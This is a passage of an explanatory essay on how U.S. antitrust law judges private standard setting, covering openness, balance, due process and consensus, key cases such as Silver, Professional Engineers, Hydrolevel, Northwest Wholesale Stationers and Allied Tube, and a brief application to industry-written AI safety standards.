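# Openness, balance, due process and consensus as antitrust safeguards in standard setting

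## Why antitrust law cares how a standard is made

Standard setting means agreeing on common technical requirements for products. In the United States, the people who do this are often competitors, and agreements among competitors are suspect under antitrust law, which protects competition between firms. Courts and regulators still accept most standards because most benefit buyers. They look harder when a group of firms appears to have used a standard against a rival or the group's own customers, and their judgment then depends heavily on how the group reached its decision. Federal policy lists five safeguards for that process: openness, balance of interests, due process, an appeals process and consensus.

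### Standards and the organisations that write them

A technical standard is a specification that many parties use repeatedly. It may define terms, fix dimensions, prescribe a test method or set a level of performance. The two federal antitrust agencies, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Department of Justice (DOJ), describe two main types in *Competitive Aspects of Collaborative Standard Setting* (2010). Interoperability standards let products from different firms work together. Performance standards, which include most safety standards, set a minimum that every product in a category must meet.

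In many countries a single national organisation, often part of the government, writes most of the standards. The American system is private and divided by industry. Its standards bodies include professional societies, such as the American Society of Mechanical Engineers, which publishes safety codes for boilers, and broad membership associations, such as the National Fire Protection Association, which publishes the electrical code. Company consortia are also standards bodies, and they usually charge for membership and take on fewer procedural duties. Sometimes buyers choose the standard instead, as they did when VHS video recorders drove out Sony's Betamax.

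These private standards are voluntary in that no statute compels a firm to follow them, but in practice a firm may have little choice. Local governments across the country copied the electrical code into their building rules, so products the code did not permit could not lawfully be used in new buildings. Even when no government adopts a standard, it can determine what shops stock and what insurers cover.

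The American National Standards Institute (ANSI), a private membership organisation, coordinates much of this activity. Its name causes confusion because it appears in the titles of standards that ANSI did not write. The International Safety Equipment Association, for instance, wrote ANSI/ISEA Z358.1, as ANSI explains in a blog post on who develops standards. ANSI accredits standards bodies whose written procedures meet its requirements, and approves individual standards from those bodies as American National Standards. It also represents the United States in the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). By November 2025 there were 235 accredited bodies and more than 14,000 American National Standards, according to ANSI's training slides, *American National Standards (ANS) Process* (2025).

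ANSI's rules apply only to standards that carry the label, so an accredited body may publish other standards outside them. Some important bodies are not accredited, including the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's basic protocols. ANSI's review board mainly checks whether a standards body gave notice, heard objections and reached consensus, and it does not redo the engineering. The board has some power over substance, because the Essential Requirements, the rulebook for the label, require ANSI to refuse a standard that is contrary to the public interest, contains unfair provisions or is unsuitable for national use (ANSI, 2025). ANSI cannot decide whether anyone broke the antitrust laws, and its approval gives no immunity from them.

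### One heater standard, two effects

Suppose that portable electric heaters sometimes start fires when they fall over, and that a buyer in a shop cannot tell which models are safe. Heater makers, fire officials and consumer groups therefore agree on a standard that requires a heater to switch itself off within five seconds of tipping. Buyers gain an assurance they could not get alone, and manufacturers still compete over price, noise and looks. The dangerous models lose their market, as the groups that wrote the standard intended.

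Now suppose the committee instead requires every heater to have a mechanical switch in its base, the part that the established makers already use. A newcomer sells a heater with an electronic motion sensor that cuts the power sooner and costs less, but it fails the standard. Retailers will not stock it, and cities that have adopted the standard forbid it in rented flats. The newcomer loses its customers, and buyers pay more for heaters that shut off more slowly.

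The FTC and DOJ paper notes that the federal government prefers requirements that state an outcome to requirements that prescribe a design, because stating an outcome lets firms find the cheapest way to comply. An outcome requirement can still be abused, since established makers could set the time limit at a figure that only their own products meet. A design requirement does not prove bad faith either, because the committee may have had evidence that motion sensors fail in hot rooms.

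A judge who reads only the finished document may be unable to tell an honest safety judgment from an exclusionary one. The judge can more easily assess how the document was made, including whether the newcomer had a seat on the committee, whether anyone examined its test data, who voted, and who employed the voters. These facts show whether the committee had a fair chance of finding out which switch is safer, although they don't establish the answer.

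American courts have heard disputes like this over gas burners, a boiler safety device and plastic electrical conduit. Such cases are rare. The FTC and DOJ counted only "a few" findings of liability compared with the vast number of standards written in the United States, and said the benefits of standard setting typically outweigh the lost competition.

### Section 1 of the Sherman Act

The main statute is the Sherman Act of 1890. Its first section, reproduced in FindLaw's *15 U.S.C. § 1*, declares illegal every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade or commerce among the several States". The section covers agreements between separate parties, so it applies when a heater maker and its competitors agree that everyone must use mechanical switches, but not when one maker decides on its own to keep using them.

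Read literally, the words would outlaw almost any business contract. The Supreme Court long ago limited them to unreasonable restraints, and lawyers have since argued mostly about how to identify one. Courts use two main methods.

Under the per se rule, a court condemns certain agreements, such as those to fix prices, rig bids or divide markets, without inquiring into their actual effects. Once a plaintiff proves the agreement, the defendants cannot defend it by showing that their prices were fair or that competition had become ruinous. In its plain-language guide to the antitrust laws, the FTC treats agreements to restrict output the same way, because a smaller supply drives up the price. Group boycotts, in which competitors agree not to deal with a particular firm, can also fall under the rule, so a company excluded by a standard will often try to describe its exclusion as a boycott.

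Courts usually judge all other agreements under the rule of reason, weighing an agreement's harm to competition against its benefits to competition. FTC guidance on agreements that are not inherently harmful lists three matters to examine: what kind of agreement the firms made, what harm it might do, and whether they reasonably needed it to obtain the benefits they claim. In the heater dispute, the newcomer's own lost sales would not be enough; it would need evidence that buyers faced higher prices, fewer choices or slower improvement. The established makers would argue that the standard prevented fires, and the newcomer would reply that a five-second rule would have prevented them just as well.

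Standard setting normally receives this second, more forgiving treatment. The exception the agencies named in 2010 is a standards process used as a sham to cover plain price fixing or bid rigging. If the heater makers used their safety meetings to agree on a minimum price, the per se rule would apply even if the meetings were open, balanced and carefully minuted. Fair procedure can support the claim that a standard rests on technical merit, but it cannot make a price agreement lawful.

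Antitrust penalties are large enough to shape how standards bodies behave. A criminal conviction under section 1 can bring a fine of up to $100 million for a corporation, and up to $1 million and ten years in prison for an individual. Prosecutors generally reserve criminal charges for clear and intentional violations, such as price fixing. A standards body has more reason to fear a civil suit from an injured company, since private parties bring most antitrust cases. Under the Clayton Act of 1914, a successful plaintiff recovers treble damages, or three times its proven loss. If the newcomer proved that the standard had cost it $2 million in profits, the defendants would owe $6 million.

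The FTC and DOJ withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors, issued in 2000, in December 2024, as CCIA (2026), a technology trade association, recounts in comments to the agencies. The agencies have since asked the public what should replace the guidelines, and the law firm Wiley, in *DOJ and FTC Seek Public Input on New Competitor Collaboration Guidance*, includes standard setting among the activities concerned. The withdrawal did not change the statutes or court decisions, but companies lost a document that explained how the enforcers would reason.

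### What each safeguard is for

Openness means that anyone directly and materially affected may take part, without undue cost or membership conditions. It is meant to stop established firms from writing a rule before their rivals or customers learn of it. Balance means that no interest category (a class of participants with the same stake, such as producers or users) has enough seats to decide alone. It is meant to prevent packing, where one side wins by bringing more voters.

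Due process, in its narrower sense, means published rules, notice, time to comment and a fair hearing of objections. It prevents a committee from calling a vote at short notice or leaving a rival's test results unread. In a procedural appeal, a participant can complain to an impartial panel that the committee broke its rules or did not fairly hear a technical objection, so the people accused of an abuse are not the only judges of it. Consensus means general agreement, not necessarily unanimity, reached after the participants have considered objections. It stops a bare majority from imposing its preference without answering the minority's arguments.

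The safeguards overlap, and standards bodies disagree about how many they need. The IETF told the federal government in 2012 that a separate balance requirement largely duplicated openness and due process. That position suits an organisation that charges no membership fee and attracts many volunteers, but an open process can still leave some interests unrepresented, because travel and unpaid time deter people whom the rules allow to take part. ANSI's slides cite ISO records for 2023 in which consumer representatives made up less than 2 percent of the participants in ISO's technical committees.

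### Label, federal policy and liability

Very similar words appear in ANSI's rules, federal policy and court opinions, but they do not carry the same force in all three.

ANSI's Essential Requirements bind only standards bodies that seek to publish their standards as American National Standards. A body that breaks them risks losing its accreditation and the approval of its standards.

Circular A-119 is a policy document from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees the management of federal agencies. The current version took effect on 27 January 2016 (OMB, 2016). Together with a 1995 statute, the National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act, it instructs agencies to consider private voluntary consensus standards before writing their own, as ANSI's *Office of Management and Budget Releases Revised Circular A-119* (2016) summarises. The circular lists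 the attributes that make a standard a voluntary consensus standard. Its instructions apply to agencies, so a private group that lacks those attributes breaks no law, but it loses its claim to the federal preference for such standards.

Antitrust liability depends only on the antitrust statutes as courts apply them. In *Understanding "Balance" Requirements for Standards-Development Organizations* (2019), Jorge Contreras, a law professor at the University of Utah, ranked balance rules by their legal force. The baseline rule, which binds everyone, prohibits deliberately corrupting the process, for example by paying people to join a meeting solely to vote. Federal policy adds that no single interest should dominate, ANSI adds a duty to seek out missing interests, and some bodies impose numerical quotas on themselves. Contreras argued that failing to meet these added requirements is not in itself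 an antitrust violation, because domination by one group does not always harm competition. Contreras has some stake in this reading, having served as legal counsel to the IETF, which has no formal balance rule. The reading still fits the documents, since neither ANSI nor OMB has the power to define an antitrust offence.

Following a standards body's rules is evidence of fairness, but a court may find it insufficient. In *Allied Tube* (1988), the conduit case, the Supreme Court upheld a verdict against a steel company that had packed a meeting, and warned that a standards body cannot validate its members' anticompetitive conduct by adopting inadequate rules.

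The Standards Development Organization Advancement Act of 2004 requires courts to apply the rule of reason, rather than the per se rule, to the standards work of a body whose procedures have the five attributes in Circular A-119, a federal policy document. Lacking those attributes is not an offence, but a body that lacks them cannot claim this protection if someone sues.

### The same problem in AI safety

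A few companies hold much of the knowledge needed to write safety standards for advanced AI. These frontier developers, which build the most capable models, know how their models behave in training and which tests reveal dangerous abilities, but they also compete for customers. A standard written without them might miss the real hazards. If they write it alone, they can choose requirements that suit their own methods, or a testing regime that a smaller rival cannot afford, and the rival, like the newcomer in the heater case, will struggle to prove that safety was not the reason. The subject matter adds another risk. The FTC's guide lists capacity and research plans among the topics that can draw antitrust scrutiny when competitors discuss them, and developers can hardly discuss how fast to build more powerful models without touching on both. The question became pressing in September 2026,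 when news outlets reported that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were planning a joint authority to set safety standards for their industry.

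## 1961 to 1985: courts and the FTC weigh fair procedure

The law that such an authority would face comes from older industries. Between 1961 and 1985, American judges went from suspecting private standards to considering whether the excluded firm had received a fair hearing. A later ruling then sharply limited how much a hearing could affect the outcome of an antitrust case.

### A gas burner without a seal

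Radiant Burners, a company in Lombard, Illinois, made a ceramic gas burner for heating houses. The American Gas Association ran laboratories that tested burners and put a seal of approval on those that passed. Radiant submitted its burner twice and did not get the seal. It then sued the association and ten of its members, which were pipeline companies, gas distributors and burner manufacturers.

Radiant alleged in its complaint that the tests followed no objective standard and that its competitors influenced the results. It said its burner was safer and more efficient than models the association had approved, and just as durable. Its most important allegation was that the association's utility members, including Peoples and Northern, refused to supply gas for any burner without the seal.

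The lower courts dismissed the case before trial. The court of appeals held that the alleged facts did not amount to a boycott, and that without one an injured competitor must show economic harm to the public at large. Radiant had not claimed that fewer burners were being sold or that the public had lost a better product. In *Radiant Burners, Inc. v. Peoples Gas Light and Coke Company* (1961), the U.S. Supreme Court reversed. It relied on *Klor's*, a 1959 decision about a small appliance shop whose larger neighbour had allegedly persuaded manufacturers to stop supplying it. Radiant could not sell its burners, "whatever may be their virtues", if customers could not buy gas to run them. An agreement to withhold the gas was the kind of restraint the Sherman Act forbids, and Radiant did not have to prove separate harm to the public.

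Despite its tone, the ruling held only that the trial judge should not have dismissed the complaint, whose allegations the Court had to assume were true. Nobody had yet examined the burner or the tests. Still, the opinion gave standards bodies little reassurance, because it did not discuss how an honest testing programme might defend itself. One possible limit on the ruling is that the alleged boycott depended on the utilities withholding gas. A missing seal would have done far less damage if customers had remained free to ignore it.

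### A dealer cut off without reasons

Two years later the Court heard a case in which the defendant had a much stronger justification for excluding someone, and it decided the case on the fairness of the defendant's procedure.

Harold Silver opened a securities business in Dallas in 1955, dealing mainly in municipal bonds, and added a second firm in 1958 to trade corporate securities outside the exchanges. Neither firm belonged to the New York Stock Exchange. Both relied on private telephone lines to larger firms for instant price quotations. Many of those larger firms were Exchange members, and its rules required them to get approval for the lines. The Exchange gave temporary approval in the summer of 1958. On 12 February 1959, without warning Silver, it withdrew that approval and told its members to disconnect the lines.

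The lines were gone by the beginning of March. Silver telephoned, wrote letters and travelled to New York to ask for an explanation. Officials repeatedly told him that the Exchange did not disclose its reasons. By his account, one firm soon stopped operating and the other survived on a much smaller scale.

In *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963), the U.S. Supreme Court held the Exchange liable. Justice Arthur Goldberg, writing for the majority, reasoned that in an ordinary industry, a trade association and its members would commit a group boycott, illegal per se, if they jointly cut off a competitor's essential service. But the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 required exchanges to police their members, who could harm investors by trading with dishonest or undercapitalised outsiders. An exchange could hardly do this without sometimes restraining an outsider's trade.

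The 1934 Act contained no express exemption from the antitrust laws, so Goldberg allowed the Exchange an implied one only as far as the Act needed it to work. He concluded that the Act did not need the disconnection as the Exchange had carried it out, because concealing the charges from the accused firm served none of the Act's purposes.

Goldberg gave practical reasons for requiring notice and a hearing. Officials who must state their grounds are less likely to make accusations they cannot support. The accused may have facts the officials lack that would correct a one-sided report. A hearing also leaves a record, without which a judge reviewing the exclusion would struggle to find out what happened. The Exchange worried that disclosing its sources would expose it to defamation suits, but the Court thought existing legal privileges and a closed hearing would remove most of that risk. The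 Court also noted that the Exchange's constitution already promised notice and a hearing to members accused of breaking its rules.

The Exchange revealed most of its reasons for cutting Silver off only during the lawsuit. The Court declined to consider whether those reasons were good. It said in a footnote that a judge could not reliably work out afterward how a proper hearing would have ended.

Justice Potter Stewart dissented, joined by Justice John Marshall Harlan. He wrote that, under the majority's reasoning, a swindler could collect treble damages from an exchange that had disconnected him without a hearing, even if the exchange proved the swindle in its defence. Stewart would have protected any action an exchange took in good faith to carry out its statutory duty. He also argued that fair methods had never been a test of antitrust liability. He cited *Fashion Originators' Guild* (1941),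 in which dress designers had organised a boycott of shops that sold copies of their designs. The Court condemned the boycott although the designers had set up trial and appeal tribunals to decide whether a garment was a copy.

The majority's answer depended partly on a gap in the 1934 Act. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) could ask an exchange to change its rules but could not review how the exchange applied them to a particular firm. The SEC did review disciplinary decisions by the National Association of Securities Dealers, the forerunner of today's FINRA. Where no agency could review an exchange's decision, the Court was unwilling to deny the excluded firm an antitrust suit.

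Other plaintiffs quickly tried to extend the *Silver* ruling. In the 1967 case *Max L. Cowen v. New York Stock Exchange*, a man who had lost his job at a securities firm argued that the Exchange had told the firm to dismiss him, and that under *Silver* the Exchange had violated the Sherman Act by not giving him a hearing first. Accepting that argument would have turned a ruling about the limits of a statutory exemption into a general right to a hearing. The Supreme Court did not address the argument directly until 1985.

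### Safety as a defence

The dispute in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978) was over whether competitors may restrain competition because they believe competition is dangerous. Nobody in the case complained of being denied a hearing.

The society had 69,000 members, about 12,000 of whom were consulting engineers. A section of its code of ethics, adopted in 1964, forbade members to give a prospective client any price information that would let the client compare engineers before choosing one. The client was to select an engineer on background and reputation and only then discuss the fee. If they could not agree, the client could start over with another engineer. An engineer whose client insisted on competing bids had to try to change the client's mind and, if that failed, withdraw.

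The federal government sued in 1972. The society admitted the essential facts and defended the ban on safety grounds. It argued that an economical and efficient design takes more testing and calculation than a wasteful one, so an engineer who won a job on price would be tempted to skimp on that work. Clients would then save on fees but pay more for the structure, the society said, and some structures would endanger the public.

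The trial judge made no finding on whether any of this was true, and the U.S. Supreme Court agreed that none was needed. Justice John Paul Stevens explained that under the rule of reason, despite its name, courts consider only a restraint's effect on competition, not every reasonable argument for it. The society argued that the ban protected quality, which it could do only by keeping prices up. Stevens called this argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Congress had already decided in favour of competition, and an industry that thinks itself a special case must ask Congress for an exemption. The courts could not make an exception for hazardous products either, because cars, drugs, food and aircraft parts can all cause serious harm if badly made, and an exception that covered them would amount to repealing the statute.

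The decision did not make safety standards unlawful. The opinion noted in a footnote that courts had upheld marketing restrictions related to product safety, provided they had no anticompetitive effect and were reasonably ancillary to protecting the public or the seller. It also left the society free to ask the trial court to permit a narrower rule aimed at deceptively low bids. A safety standard for boilers can be defended as an aid to competition because it can help buyers compare boilers. The engineers' ban withheld the information clients needed to compare prices, on the claim that they would choose badly if allowed to do so.

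Justice Harry Blackmun, joined by Justice William Rehnquist, agreed with the result because the ban was far broader than the society's own argument required. It applied even when a client had given several engineers full details of the project. But Blackmun would have left open whether courts could ever count benefits other than increased competition in favor of a profession's rule. The majority's opinion largely ruled that out, and it remains a serious obstacle for any group of companies that wants to defend an agreement by arguing that competition itself is unsafe. A hearing, a balanced committee or a long comment period would not have helped the engineers, because the Court objected to the society's justification for the ban, not to how the society had adopted it.

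### From a missing seal to a misused letter

Lower courts had to decide what *Radiant Burners* meant for a testing body that withheld its seal but did not organise a boycott. The National Sanitation Foundation wrote sanitation standards for food equipment and let products that met them carry its mark. Eliason Corporation, a Michigan manufacturer of walk-in coolers, sued the foundation and others in April 1971. In its trial findings in *Eliason Corp. v. National Sanitation Foundation* (1977), the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan listed the defendants as six businesses, three non-profit corporations and nine individuals.

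Eliason lost, and in 1980 the federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit upheld the result under the rule of reason. To win, a manufacturer had to show either that the body had discriminated against it relative to its competitors, or that the programme as a whole was plainly anticompetitive and unreasonable. This test is considerably more favourable to standards bodies than the language of 1961. It also gives a body that has applied the same published criteria to everyone a good defence against a charge of discrimination.

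The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) had no such answer when its case reached the Supreme Court in 1982. Most states had written the society's boiler code into law. The code required a device that shuts off a boiler's fuel when the water falls too low, because a boiler that runs dry can explode. McDonnell & Miller dominated the market for these devices. Hydrolevel, a small competitor, had developed a version with a time delay, and in 1971 it won an important customer from McDonnell & Miller.

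John James, a vice president of McDonnell & Miller, was also vice-chairman of the ASME subcommittee that interpreted the relevant part of the code. Its chairman, T. R. Hardin, was an executive of a boiler insurance company. Hydrolevel's side told the U.S. Supreme Court at oral argument that James and other McDonnell & Miller officers had dinner with Hardin at a hotel, where they discussed how to send ASME a question that looked routine and would draw a useful answer. McDonnell & Miller then wrote to ask whether a cutoff with a time delay met the code. ASME's staff passed the letter to Hardin, who prepared a reply that went out on ASME's stationery and implied that such a device was unsafe. McDonnell & Miller's sales staff showed the reply to customers.

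No full committee had considered the question. ASME's procedures allowed the chairman to answer an inquiry unofficially, so one volunteer could write a reply that buyers took for the society's judgment. The code did not change. Safeguards that apply only when a body writes or revises a standard would not have covered the abuse, because it occurred when the code was interpreted.

In *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel* (1982), the U.S. Supreme Court held ASME liable under the doctrine of apparent authority, which makes an organisation answer for an agent whom outsiders reasonably take to be speaking for it. The Court rejected ASME's argument that it should not pay for the conduct of volunteers who had acted for someone else's benefit. It reasoned that ASME, by lending its reputation to its subcommittee officials, gave them the power to hurt a business, and that ASME was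 best placed to prevent them from abusing that power.

The Court rejected two narrower rules. One would have made ASME liable only if it had approved its agents' acts. A society could then have avoided liability by supervising its committees as little as possible, because it could not approve acts it did not know about. The other would have required proof that the agents meant to benefit ASME, but whether they meant to do so had no bearing on the harm to competition. Three justices dissented, objecting among other things to treble damages against a non-profit society that had gained nothing from the scheme. The majority's rule gave standards bodies a direct financial reason to check who was answering questions in their name and who employed those people.

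### The rule the FTC did not issue

While the courts decided individual disputes, the FTC proposed a trade regulation rule in December 1978 for the whole field of standards and certification. The rule would have required standards bodies to give notice of their proceedings, let affected parties take part, and provide a way to appeal. Because trade regulation rules have legal force, a body that skipped a required step could have broken the law even if nobody proved any harm to competition. Cowen had tried to derive roughly the same position from *Silver*.

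In the Federal Trade Commission Improvements Act of 1980, Congress barred the FTC from regulating standards and certification through its power to make rules against unfair or deceptive practices. The FTC still claimed the power to make rules against unfair methods of competition, but this was a less secure legal basis. The staff continued the rulemaking on that basis, and their 1983 final report described ways in which standards and seals could keep worthwhile products off the market. The Commission did not adopt a rule. It turned to individual cases, in which it had to show what a particular body had done wrong but did not have to defend one set of procedures for thousands of very different committees.

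One of those cases ended in a 1985 order against the American Society of Sanitary Engineering, which wrote plumbing standards. The FTC charged that the society had refused to accommodate a new type of toilet-tank valve in its standards because only one manufacturer made it. Such a policy falls hardest on a firm with a new invention, even though it applies to everyone. The society consented to the order, so no court tested the FTC's theory. The order showed other standards bodies what the FTC had objected to in a case about one plumbing product, but it did not give them the general list of required procedures that the 1978 proposal would have provided.

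### What a missing hearing can prove

Pacific Stationery ran an office supply shop in Portland, Oregon, and did some wholesale business. Since 1958 it had belonged to Northwest Wholesale Stationers, a cooperative through which retailers bought their stock. Northwest charged members and non-members the same prices but distributed its profits to members as a rebate, so members in effect paid less for supplies. In 1978 the cooperative expelled Pacific without explanation, notice or a hearing.

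Pacific's lawsuit relied on *Silver* and centred on Northwest's failure to hold a hearing. The trial judge applied the rule of reason, found no anticompetitive effect and ruled for Northwest. The appeals court reversed. Section 4 of the Robinson-Patman Act, a price discrimination statute, permits cooperatives to pay rebates to their members, and the court read this permission as a mandate for cooperatives to regulate themselves, comparable to the mandate that the 1934 Act gave stock exchanges. The court reasoned that Northwest had lost the protection of that mandate by offering no procedural safeguards, which made the expulsion a group boycott, illegal per se.

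All seven justices who took part in *Northwest Wholesale Stationers, Inc. v. Pacific Stationery & Printing Co.* (1985) disagreed with the Ninth Circuit. Justice William Brennan's opinion first rejected the comparison with the stock exchange. Section 4 of the Robinson-Patman Act was a narrow immunity from that act's ban on price discrimination. It did not give cooperatives a general duty to police anyone, and it did not displace any part of the Sherman Act.

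Brennan then reasoned that procedure does not determine antitrust liability. If the expulsion was a per se violation, "no amount of procedural protection would save it", and if it was not a violation, the lack of a hearing could not make it a per se one. Stewart's dissent had illustrated the first point in 1963 with the dress designers' tribunals. With the second, Brennan rejected Pacific's case as its lawyers had framed it, along with the idea that the Sherman Act gives every excluded firm a right to be heard.

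The Court also narrowed when an expulsion counts as a boycott. Cooperatives have ordinary reasons to remove members, so a judge cannot presume that an expulsion harms competition. The plaintiff must first show that the group has market power or exclusive access to something competitors need. Pacific had not tried to show either, because it had based its case on the missing hearing. The Court sent the case back for the appeals court to review the trial judge's finding that competition had not suffered.

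Radiant's complaint would probably still survive under this approach, because a burner company needs customers who can buy gas and the defendants included the firms that sold it. A manufacturer denied a seal that its customers are free to disregard would have a much weaker claim. This distinction suggests that a standards body's antitrust exposure grows with the number of regulators, retailers or insurers who insist on its approval, whatever its procedures.

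The Court distinguished *Silver* without overruling it, and *Silver* itself offers some support for the narrow reading. Goldberg had written that the antitrust laws did not themselves require notice and a hearing. The Exchange lost because it had gone beyond what the 1934 Act could excuse. But the opinion's footnotes went further, describing procedural safeguards that the antitrust laws "make imperative in cases like this", so the appeals court in Pacific's case had some basis for its reading. Brennan's opinion settled the matter in favour of Goldberg's main text.

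On that reading, *Silver* applies when an agreement would otherwise be an unlawful boycott and the defendants ask a court to excuse it because a federal statute made them responsible for policing others. Even in those cases, the ruling lost some of its importance in 1975, when Congress gave the SEC power to review an exchange's decision to deny a firm access to its services. *Silver* does not cover a private standards body with no statutory mandate. Such a body has no duty under the Sherman Act to hold hearings and gains no exemption if it does.

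Goldberg's practical case for hearings has lasted better than the holding. Under the rule of reason, courts look at both why a group imposed a restraint and what effect it had. A committee will find it hard to persuade a judge that a rival's test results explain its decision if it refused to read them, but if it answered them in writing, it can produce the answer. This evidence helps a plaintiff only once there is some harm to competition to explain. Pacific could prove that the cooperative had treated it unfairly, but the Court still required it to show how the expulsion had affected the market for office supplies.

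## 1988 onward: Allied Tube and what later courts made of it

In Allied Tube, the next major case, a jury found harm to competition as well as unfair treatment, unlike in Pacific Stationery. The defendant, a steel company, had won a vote against a rival's product without breaking any of the standards body's rules, so the Supreme Court had to decide how far following those rules protected it from antitrust liability. The decision restored some of the importance that procedure had lost in 1985.

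### A plastic tube and a meeting in Boston

Carlon, a subsidiary of Indian Head, made a flexible polyvinyl chloride tube that carries electrical wires through walls and floors. Steel conduit did the same job, and Allied Tube & Conduit was the country's largest producer. To compete, Carlon needed its tube approved under the National Electrical Code, which the National Fire Protection Association (NFPA) revises every three years. Private laboratories, insurers, inspectors and distributors relied on the code, so an unapproved product was hard to sell even where no local law had adopted the code.

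Carlon made its proposal in 1978. The NFPA panel responsible for that part of the code first rejected the tube, then approved it in December 1979. The panel's decision still needed approval by a simple majority of the members attending the 1980 annual meeting. According to the *Brief of the United States and the Federal Trade Commission Amicus Curiae*, which the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission filed as non-parties to the lawsuit, Allied agreed with other steel companies to sign up new members who would outvote the tube's supporters, and it paid the dues and expenses of 155 of them.

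The lawyers gave further details when they argued *Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head, Inc.* (1988) in the U.S. Supreme Court. The NFPA had about 31,500 members, and anyone who had belonged for 30 days could vote. Businesses could choose their representatives and tell them how to vote. Allied's 155 recruits included executives, employees, sales agents and the wife of a sales director. The other steel companies' recruits brought the bloc to 230 votes. On 20 May 1980 the meeting rejected the proposal for the tube by 394 to 390. Without the bloc, the proposal would have passed by 390 to 164, assuming the whole bloc voted as its sponsors intended.

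Carlon appealed to the NFPA's Standards Council and then to its Board of Directors, both of which could consider new evidence, and lost each time. It then asked for a temporary amendment to the code and was refused. Allied's lawyer, Marvin Frankel, said that unresolved doubts about fire safety were a serious factor in that last refusal. A few years later the NFPA allowed the tube in buildings of up to three storeys, and in 1987 it dropped the height limit, according to Carlon's lawyer, Fredric Yerman.

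By then Carlon had sued. Its October 1981 complaint named both Allied and the NFPA, but Carlon dropped the NFPA before trial. The jury awarded $3.8 million "before trebling", as Judge Lumbard of the federal appeals court for the Second Circuit noted. The jury found that the packing of the meeting was a substantial or material factor in keeping the tube out of the code. It also found that Allied had "subverted" the NFPA's consensus process, harmed competition and unreasonably restrained trade.

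The jury also found that Allied had broken no NFPA rule and that Carlon had received a full and effective appeal. Carlon objected that these answers contradicted the finding of subversion. The trial judge disagreed, because he had told the jurors they could consider whether Allied had obeyed the letter of the rules while defeating their spirit.

The trial judge nevertheless set the verdict aside, reasoning that joint efforts to influence legislation are immune from the Sherman Act and that governments routinely enacted the code. The appeals court reinstated the verdict, and the U.S. Supreme Court agreed by seven votes to two in *Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head, Inc.* (1988). It held that this immunity does not protect an economically interested company that helps to decide a product standard in a private association of market participants, at least from liability for the harm the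 standard does in the market by its own force.

### Why obeying the rules was not enough

Justice William Brennan wrote the opinion, as he had in the 1985 stationery case. He reasoned that Allied's literal compliance with the NFPA's rules did not settle whether its conduct was valid, because the code's hoped-for benefits to competition depended on "safeguards sufficient to prevent the standard-setting process from being biased" by members with an economic interest in restraining competition. If an association's rules lack such safeguards, its members cannot excuse their conduct by showing that they followed the rules.

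This is consistent with the earlier ruling. In 1985 Brennan had denied that a missing hearing could make a lawful act unlawful. In 1988 he was considering what benefits a standard must provide to justify the competition it removes. Yerman had set out the reasoning at the hearing. Courts tolerate a code written by competitors because buyers gain from standards chosen on their merits. When one side fills the meeting with people who will vote no whatever the evidence, the result no longer reflects the merits, and the usual justification for the exclusion no longer applies.

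Justice Antonin Scalia doubted that the manner of the exclusion should matter, telling Yerman that the effect on the market was the same however Allied had brought it about. He suggested that one could perhaps punish people for subverting a private club's rules, but said that the Sherman Act is about unreasonable restraints of trade. He also read the jury's answers to mean that the steel companies had believed, at least in part, that the tube was dangerous. Frankel similarly said that both lower courts had found some scientific evidence of a hazard.

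The answer to Scalia is that courts applying the rule of reason weigh benefits as well as harm. Two exclusions can do the same damage to a manufacturer while only one of them gives builders a judgment about fire that they can trust. On the question of belief, Yerman relied on *Professional Engineers*, in which the Court had refused to let competitors defend a ban on price competition by saying that such competition was unsafe. The comparison is loose, because the engineers had objected to competition itself, whereas the steel companies could point to a specific product and a specific danger. Carlon's better argument was that the steel companies could have presented the evidence of danger at the meeting and let the members weigh it.

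It was harder to say when ordinary campaigning becomes subversion. Scalia asked about a steel company that recruited no new members but telephoned friends who already belonged and urged them to attend because the vote would affect their business. Yerman thought this would probably be lawful, and he doubted that anyone would have sued if Allied had brought ten people to a meeting where companies normally brought five. When Chief Justice William Rehnquist pressed him to name the NFPA rule Allied had broken, Yerman admitted there was none. He relied instead on an understanding, which he said everyone in the organisation shared, that a commercial interest should not dominate a meeting to change the result.

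Allied told the jury that recruiting voters was common at the NFPA, but the jury did not accept that as an excuse. Still, an unwritten understanding is an uncomfortable basis for treble damages, and Scalia remarked that people who take part in these organisations need to know what will make them liable. A standards body can reduce the uncertainty by writing the limit into its rules, for instance by capping the votes of any one interest, but the decision does not require this.

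In another hypothetical, one of the justices asked Frankel to suppose that the steel companies had persuaded the NFPA to adopt a rule giving them a veto over any change to the code. Frankel called it "a weird rule" and said he would try hard to help Yerman find a theory that would make it invalid, since no body that represents many interests could give one of them such dictatorial power. He insisted that his own case was utterly different, because at the NFPA every interest could debate and higher officials could reverse the vote. Frankel represented the company that had packed the meeting, and even he did not want to defend such a rule. His concession is not a holding, but it suggests how difficult it would be to defend a body whose written rules reserve the decision to one group of competitors.

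### The dissent's fear of treble damages

Justice Byron White dissented, joined by Justice Sandra Day O'Connor. He thought that private codes did a great deal of public good and that the decision would discourage the people best qualified to write them. Any serious safety code excludes some products, and the experts who understand a product's faults often work for its competitors. White warned that after this ruling a company would hesitate to oppose a rival's product, because it might later have to convince a jury that its motives were honest.

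The majority answered that companies remained free to present accurate scientific evidence to an impartial standards body and to argue for it vigorously, but that they risked liability if they stacked the body with decision-makers who shared their economic interest. The Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission had taken much the same position in the appeals court, saying that giving a standards body accurate technical information about the safety of a competitor's product would not generally be unlawful under the rule of reason.

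This answer covers the engineer who brings test results to a meeting. It offers less reassurance to a company whose employee also votes, because the Court withheld immunity from an interested party with decision-making power, and interested people vote in standards bodies every day. But even when a company lacks immunity, the plaintiff must still prove an unreasonable restraint. Yerman told the Court that a case like his was tough to win, and that this one was easy because nobody at the NFPA had seen anything like what happened.

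### Two years' wait for a monogram

Most disputes over standards are less dramatic than a packed meeting. A company asks for approval, a committee hesitates, and months go by. The federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit ruled on such a delay in *Consolidated Metal Products Inc v. American Petroleum Institute* on 6 June 1988, a week before the Supreme Court decided *Allied Tube*. Judge Wisdom (1988) set out the limits that plaintiffs are likely to face when no one has packed a meeting.

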